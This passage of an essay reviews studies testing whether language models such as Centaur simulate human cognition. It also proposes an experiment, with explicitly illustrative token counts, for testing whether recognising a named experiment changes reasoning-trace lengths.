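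The digits remain in the prompt while the model answers, which makes the digit-span result less surprising. A person reading the digits from a sheet of paper would also get to 256. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), ordinary language models repeated lists of more than 50 digits almost perfectly. *CogBattery* (2026) compared people with 54 models. The models were better than people at repeating nine digits forward (75% correct, compared with 33%) but worse at repeating three digits backward (61%, compared with 96%). *CogBattery* points out that such scores don't measure memory capacity when the list is still in the prompt.

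The test is still a fair objection to the claim that Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Its training data included a digit-span task, which *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists among the memory experiments. Centaur evidently learned to predict people's responses to ordinary lists without acquiring the memory limit that produced those responses. Hardly any of those people can have tried to remember 256 digits, so the training data gave little indication of how people would respond to a list that long.

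Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguished predicting the next choice from generating a whole series of choices. Suppose a person plays one slot machine 50 times, then switches to another for 50 more. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right 98 times out of 99. But if it plays by itself, it will never switch, and switching is what the experiment was designed to study.

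Centaur showed a milder version of this problem. The researchers had it choose between two machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and swapped the odds halfway through. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted less clearly to the swap, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all.

On a related task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree, but Namazova and colleagues found that it failed to reproduce the effect of having more choices left. The two groups looked at different statistics, so both could be right. A similar average score wouldn't show that the model changes its behaviour in the same situations as people.

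Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the task instructions. They chose the four tasks on which it predicted people best, and either removed the instructions or replaced them with one telling it to output "J" every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the participant's previous choices, it still did better on two of the four. Its predictions were significantly worse in all these conditions than with the original instructions, so it did use them to some extent.

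Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions. The result with only the previous choices supports this, because a model can exploit people's habits of repeating or alternating without knowing what the task is. The instruction to output "J" is a weaker test. The transcript that followed it showed a person who was earning points and didn't always press "J". Centaur was trained to predict people's next choices, so it would reasonably predict that this person would keep ignoring the instruction.

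A close fit may not require training on human choices either. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models information about the structure of one of Centaur's main tasks and found that they fitted the human data about as well as Centaur did. Information about how an experiment works can therefore help a model reproduce much of its results, which is a reason to vary that information deliberately.

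### New items

Making a small change to a familiar test item can reveal whether a model responds to the item's meaning or to its resemblance to text the model has read. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) changed a few words or letters in each of 30 moral scenarios on which language models were known to agree closely with people. In one, a man cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him. People rated this −2.94 on a scale where negative numbers mean immoral, and GPT-4o mini rated it −3.90. In the new version, he cuts it off to *shave* him. The human rating rose to 0.48, but GPT-4o mini's rating barely changed, to −3.82.

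The model might have retrieved a judgement about the original scenario, or just reacted to the idea of someone cutting off an old man's beard. Either way, it agreed with people on the original item partly because of something other than what they were judging. GPT-4o mini was a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably notice the change, but the method still works on any item whose correct response depends on a detail.

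Researchers can also write items from scratch. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) did this for a mental-imagery task from 1989. In one original item, you imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left and attach a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. McCarty and Morales used 12 of the original items and wrote 48 new ones, including a computer mouse made from an S, a C, a D and a horizontal line.

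McCarty and Morales gave the items to language models as text and to 100 people as audio recordings, and each person attempted 15. Since an image can look like several things, other people rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer matched a picture of the intended result, and McCarty and Morales averaged these ratings with their own. People scored 2.85, GPT-5 scored 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 3.65. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.13. They count this as better than people, although its p-value of 0.0067 is above the threshold of 0.0028 that they had set to allow for multiple comparisons.

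The models can't have memorised the answers to all the new items. They also made mistakes on the published ones, which suggests that they weren't simply recalling solutions. McCarty and Morales suggest that the models solved the task by manipulating descriptions, much as Pylyshyn thought people do. That would weaken the claim that the task requires pictures, but it wouldn't show how people solve it, because the same task can have both a pictorial and a verbal solution.

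This study measured answer quality, not response time. Its results do indicate that the traces contained useful work, since GPT-5's score rose from 2.04 at minimal effort to 2.53, 2.97 and 3.35 at the higher settings. The same kind of item would suit a timing experiment. The new items had two to four steps, so researchers could check whether traces get longer with each step and whether this depends on telling the model that the task is about imagery. New items prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, but it can still recognise the type of experiment.

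### A design for trace lengths

To find out whether recognition affects trace length, researchers can give a model the same new problems with and without a label that names the experiment. They then fit

tokens = a + b × difficulty + c × label + d × (difficulty × label)

Difficulty is 0, 1 or 2 for easy, medium and hard problems, and label is 0 without the label and 1 with it. The number a is the length of the trace for an easy problem without the label, and b is how many tokens each extra level of difficulty adds when there is no label. The label adds c tokens to an easy problem and changes b by d.

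The following token counts are made up for illustration, as are all the others in the rest of this section:

| Condition | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 100 | 150 | 200 | 150 |
| Label, constant shift | 160 | 210 | 260 | 210 |
| Label, changed slope | 100 | 200 | 300 | 200 |

Without the label, a is 100 and b is 50. If the label produces the constant shift, c is 60 and d is 0. The model might be adding a 60-token remark about the experiment to every trace, while difficulty has the same effect as before. If the label produces the changed slope, c is 0 and d is 50, so each level of difficulty adds 100 tokens instead of 50. We'd expect this if the model has learned that harder items should take longer and writes accordingly once it detects the experiment. The averages alone would be misleading, because they would show only that the label adds 60 tokens in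 one case and 50 in the other.

The label could also change the slope by leading the model to switch methods, as new instructions can lead people to do. To find out whether this happened, researchers would have to read the traces or test which steps the answer depends on.

#### Choosing the scale

Researchers often analyse the logarithm of trace length, as de Varda and colleagues did, and this can change the conclusion. Without the label, going from 100 tokens to 200 multiplies the length by 2, but with the label, going from 160 to 260 multiplies it by only 1.63. The average slope per level on a natural-log scale is therefore 0.35 without the label and 0.24 with it. The constant shift now appears as an interaction, with d at about −0.10, and someone who saw only the logarithms would conclude that the label had weakened the effect of difficulty.

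The reverse can happen too. If the label makes every trace 50% longer, the counts become 150, 225 and 300. The slope stays the same on the log scale but rises from 50 to 75 tokens per level on the original scale.

The right scale depends on how the label changes the traces. An extra remark of fixed length should add the same number of tokens to each trace and leave the slope unchanged on the original scale, whereas a wordier style should multiply the length of each trace by a similar factor and leave the slope unchanged on the log scale. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data, and ideally report both. Some interactions don't depend on this choice. If the label lengthens the traces for easy problems from 100 to 130 tokens and shortens those for hard problems from 200 to 170, no change of scale that preserves the order of the lengths can remove the interaction.

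An apparent interaction can also come from measuring a label's effect in probabilities rather than log-odds margins. If a label adds 1 to every margin, a margin of 0 becomes 1 and a margin of 2 becomes 3. When there are only two possible answers, the probability of the answer being scored rises from 0.50 to 0.73 in the first case and from 0.88 to 0.95 in the second. These unequal increases look like an interaction, even though the label shifts every margin equally.

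#### Choosing the labels and problems

Comparing a label with no label isn't enough, because any extra sentence might change the length of the trace. A better experiment would use several prompts of about the same length:

- A neutral description, such as "These problems are part of a routine exercise." Researchers should write several of these, since Gui and Toubia's results suggest that no single one is truly neutral.
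- The experiment's name, without its result.
- The name with the real result, that people take longer on the harder problems.
- The name with a false result, that people take equally long on all of them.

The false result provides the strongest test. If traces grow by 50 tokens per level after the neutral description, by 100 after the real result and by 10 after the false one, the slope is cognitively penetrable, because it changes with what the prompt leads the model to expect. If the slope stays near 50 in all three conditions, the stated result has little influence. That would parallel Borst and colleagues' finding that people who expected a mental image to jump into position still took longer for larger angles.

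Each problem should appear with every prompt, so that differences between problems don't affect the comparison. Researchers should also set the difficulty in advance, without using the model's trace lengths. Step count is a convenient measure, but problems with more steps also have more text to restate. With rotations, "turn it 40 degrees" and "turn it 160 degrees" are almost equally long, so restating the question can't explain much of any increase in trace length with angle. A model that works with coordinates has no obvious reason to need more steps for 160 degrees than for 40, so longer traces for larger angles could be a sign that it is reproducing the human result.

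A model might recognise the experiment without a label. Excluding traces that mention the experiment would bias the results, because mentioning it makes a trace longer and is probably more common in traces that are already long. A safer method would be to show the model each problem in a separate conversation and ask which experiment it resembles. Researchers could then check whether the label has less effect on problems the model recognises without it.

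Refusals should be counted separately. In the August 2026 experiments, gpt-oss-120b refused to divide points between two groups of people in 14.4% of textbook trials without the name and 23.8% with it. If a model refuses more often under one label, the remaining traces come from a different selection of trials, and comparing their lengths can suggest an effect that isn't there.

The experiment also has to be large enough to detect a change in slope. Suppose that the lengths of repeated traces for the same problem have a standard deviation of 60 tokens, and that the researchers collect 25 traces at each level of difficulty under each of two prompts. The standard error of d, the change in slope, is then 60/√25 = 12 tokens, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±24 tokens. The experiment would easily detect a d of 50 but would usually miss a d of 10. If the slope under the first prompt were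 50, an estimate of d = 0 would rule out an increase to 100 but not an increase to 65. The researchers would also need to use many problems to show that the result applies to others.

### Having the model predict its own traces

As a further control, the researcher can show the model a problem in a new conversation and ask it to predict how many tokens of reasoning it would write, without letting it solve the problem first. For a reasoning model, this means turning the reasoning off or limiting it to a few tokens, because the model could otherwise work out the answer and report how many tokens that took. The predicted counts will probably be inaccurate, so it is more useful to compare how they change from one problem to another.

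Suppose the real traces have 100, 150 and 200 tokens. If the model predicts 80, 130 and 180, it has the knowledge that a tacit-knowledge explanation requires, though it may not have used that knowledge when it solved the problems. If it predicts 150 for all three, the explanation becomes less likely but remains possible, because a model might be unable to state an expectation that still affects what it writes. Pylyshyn made the same point about people in his reply to the studies in which they predicted imagery results.

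The researcher should also ask a different model to make the same predictions. If it does equally well, the predictions probably come from visible features of the problems, such as their length and wording. If the original model is clearly better at predicting its own traces than those of other models, it may have some information about itself.

The most informative problems are those that look harder or easier than they are. One puzzle might have a long description but take two steps to solve, while another has a short description and takes eight. If the model predicts 300 tokens for the long one and 100 for the short one, but actually writes 120 and 280, the traces follow the work. Traces of 290 and 110 tokens would follow the expectation. With enough such puzzles, researchers can fit

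tokens = a + b × steps + g × predicted tokens

and see whether the number of steps still matters among problems that the model expects to be equally long. They also need to check how the model solved each puzzle. If it missed the short solution and worked through a long one, a long trace reflects real work.

Adding labels to this experiment would test whether the model's traces change along with its expectations. If a label raises the predicted slope from 50 to 100 tokens per level and the real slope rises by the same amount, the model's expectations are a likely cause. If only the predicted slope changes, the label has affected the model's expectations but not its traces.

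A slope that stays the same under every label could still be a learned habit. Training might have taught the model to write 50 more tokens for each additional condition in a problem, regardless of the label and even when it doesn't need them. To rule this out, researchers must either use problems where the necessary work is known, as in Palod's mazes, or remove part of the trace and measure whether accuracy falls more on problems that had longer traces.
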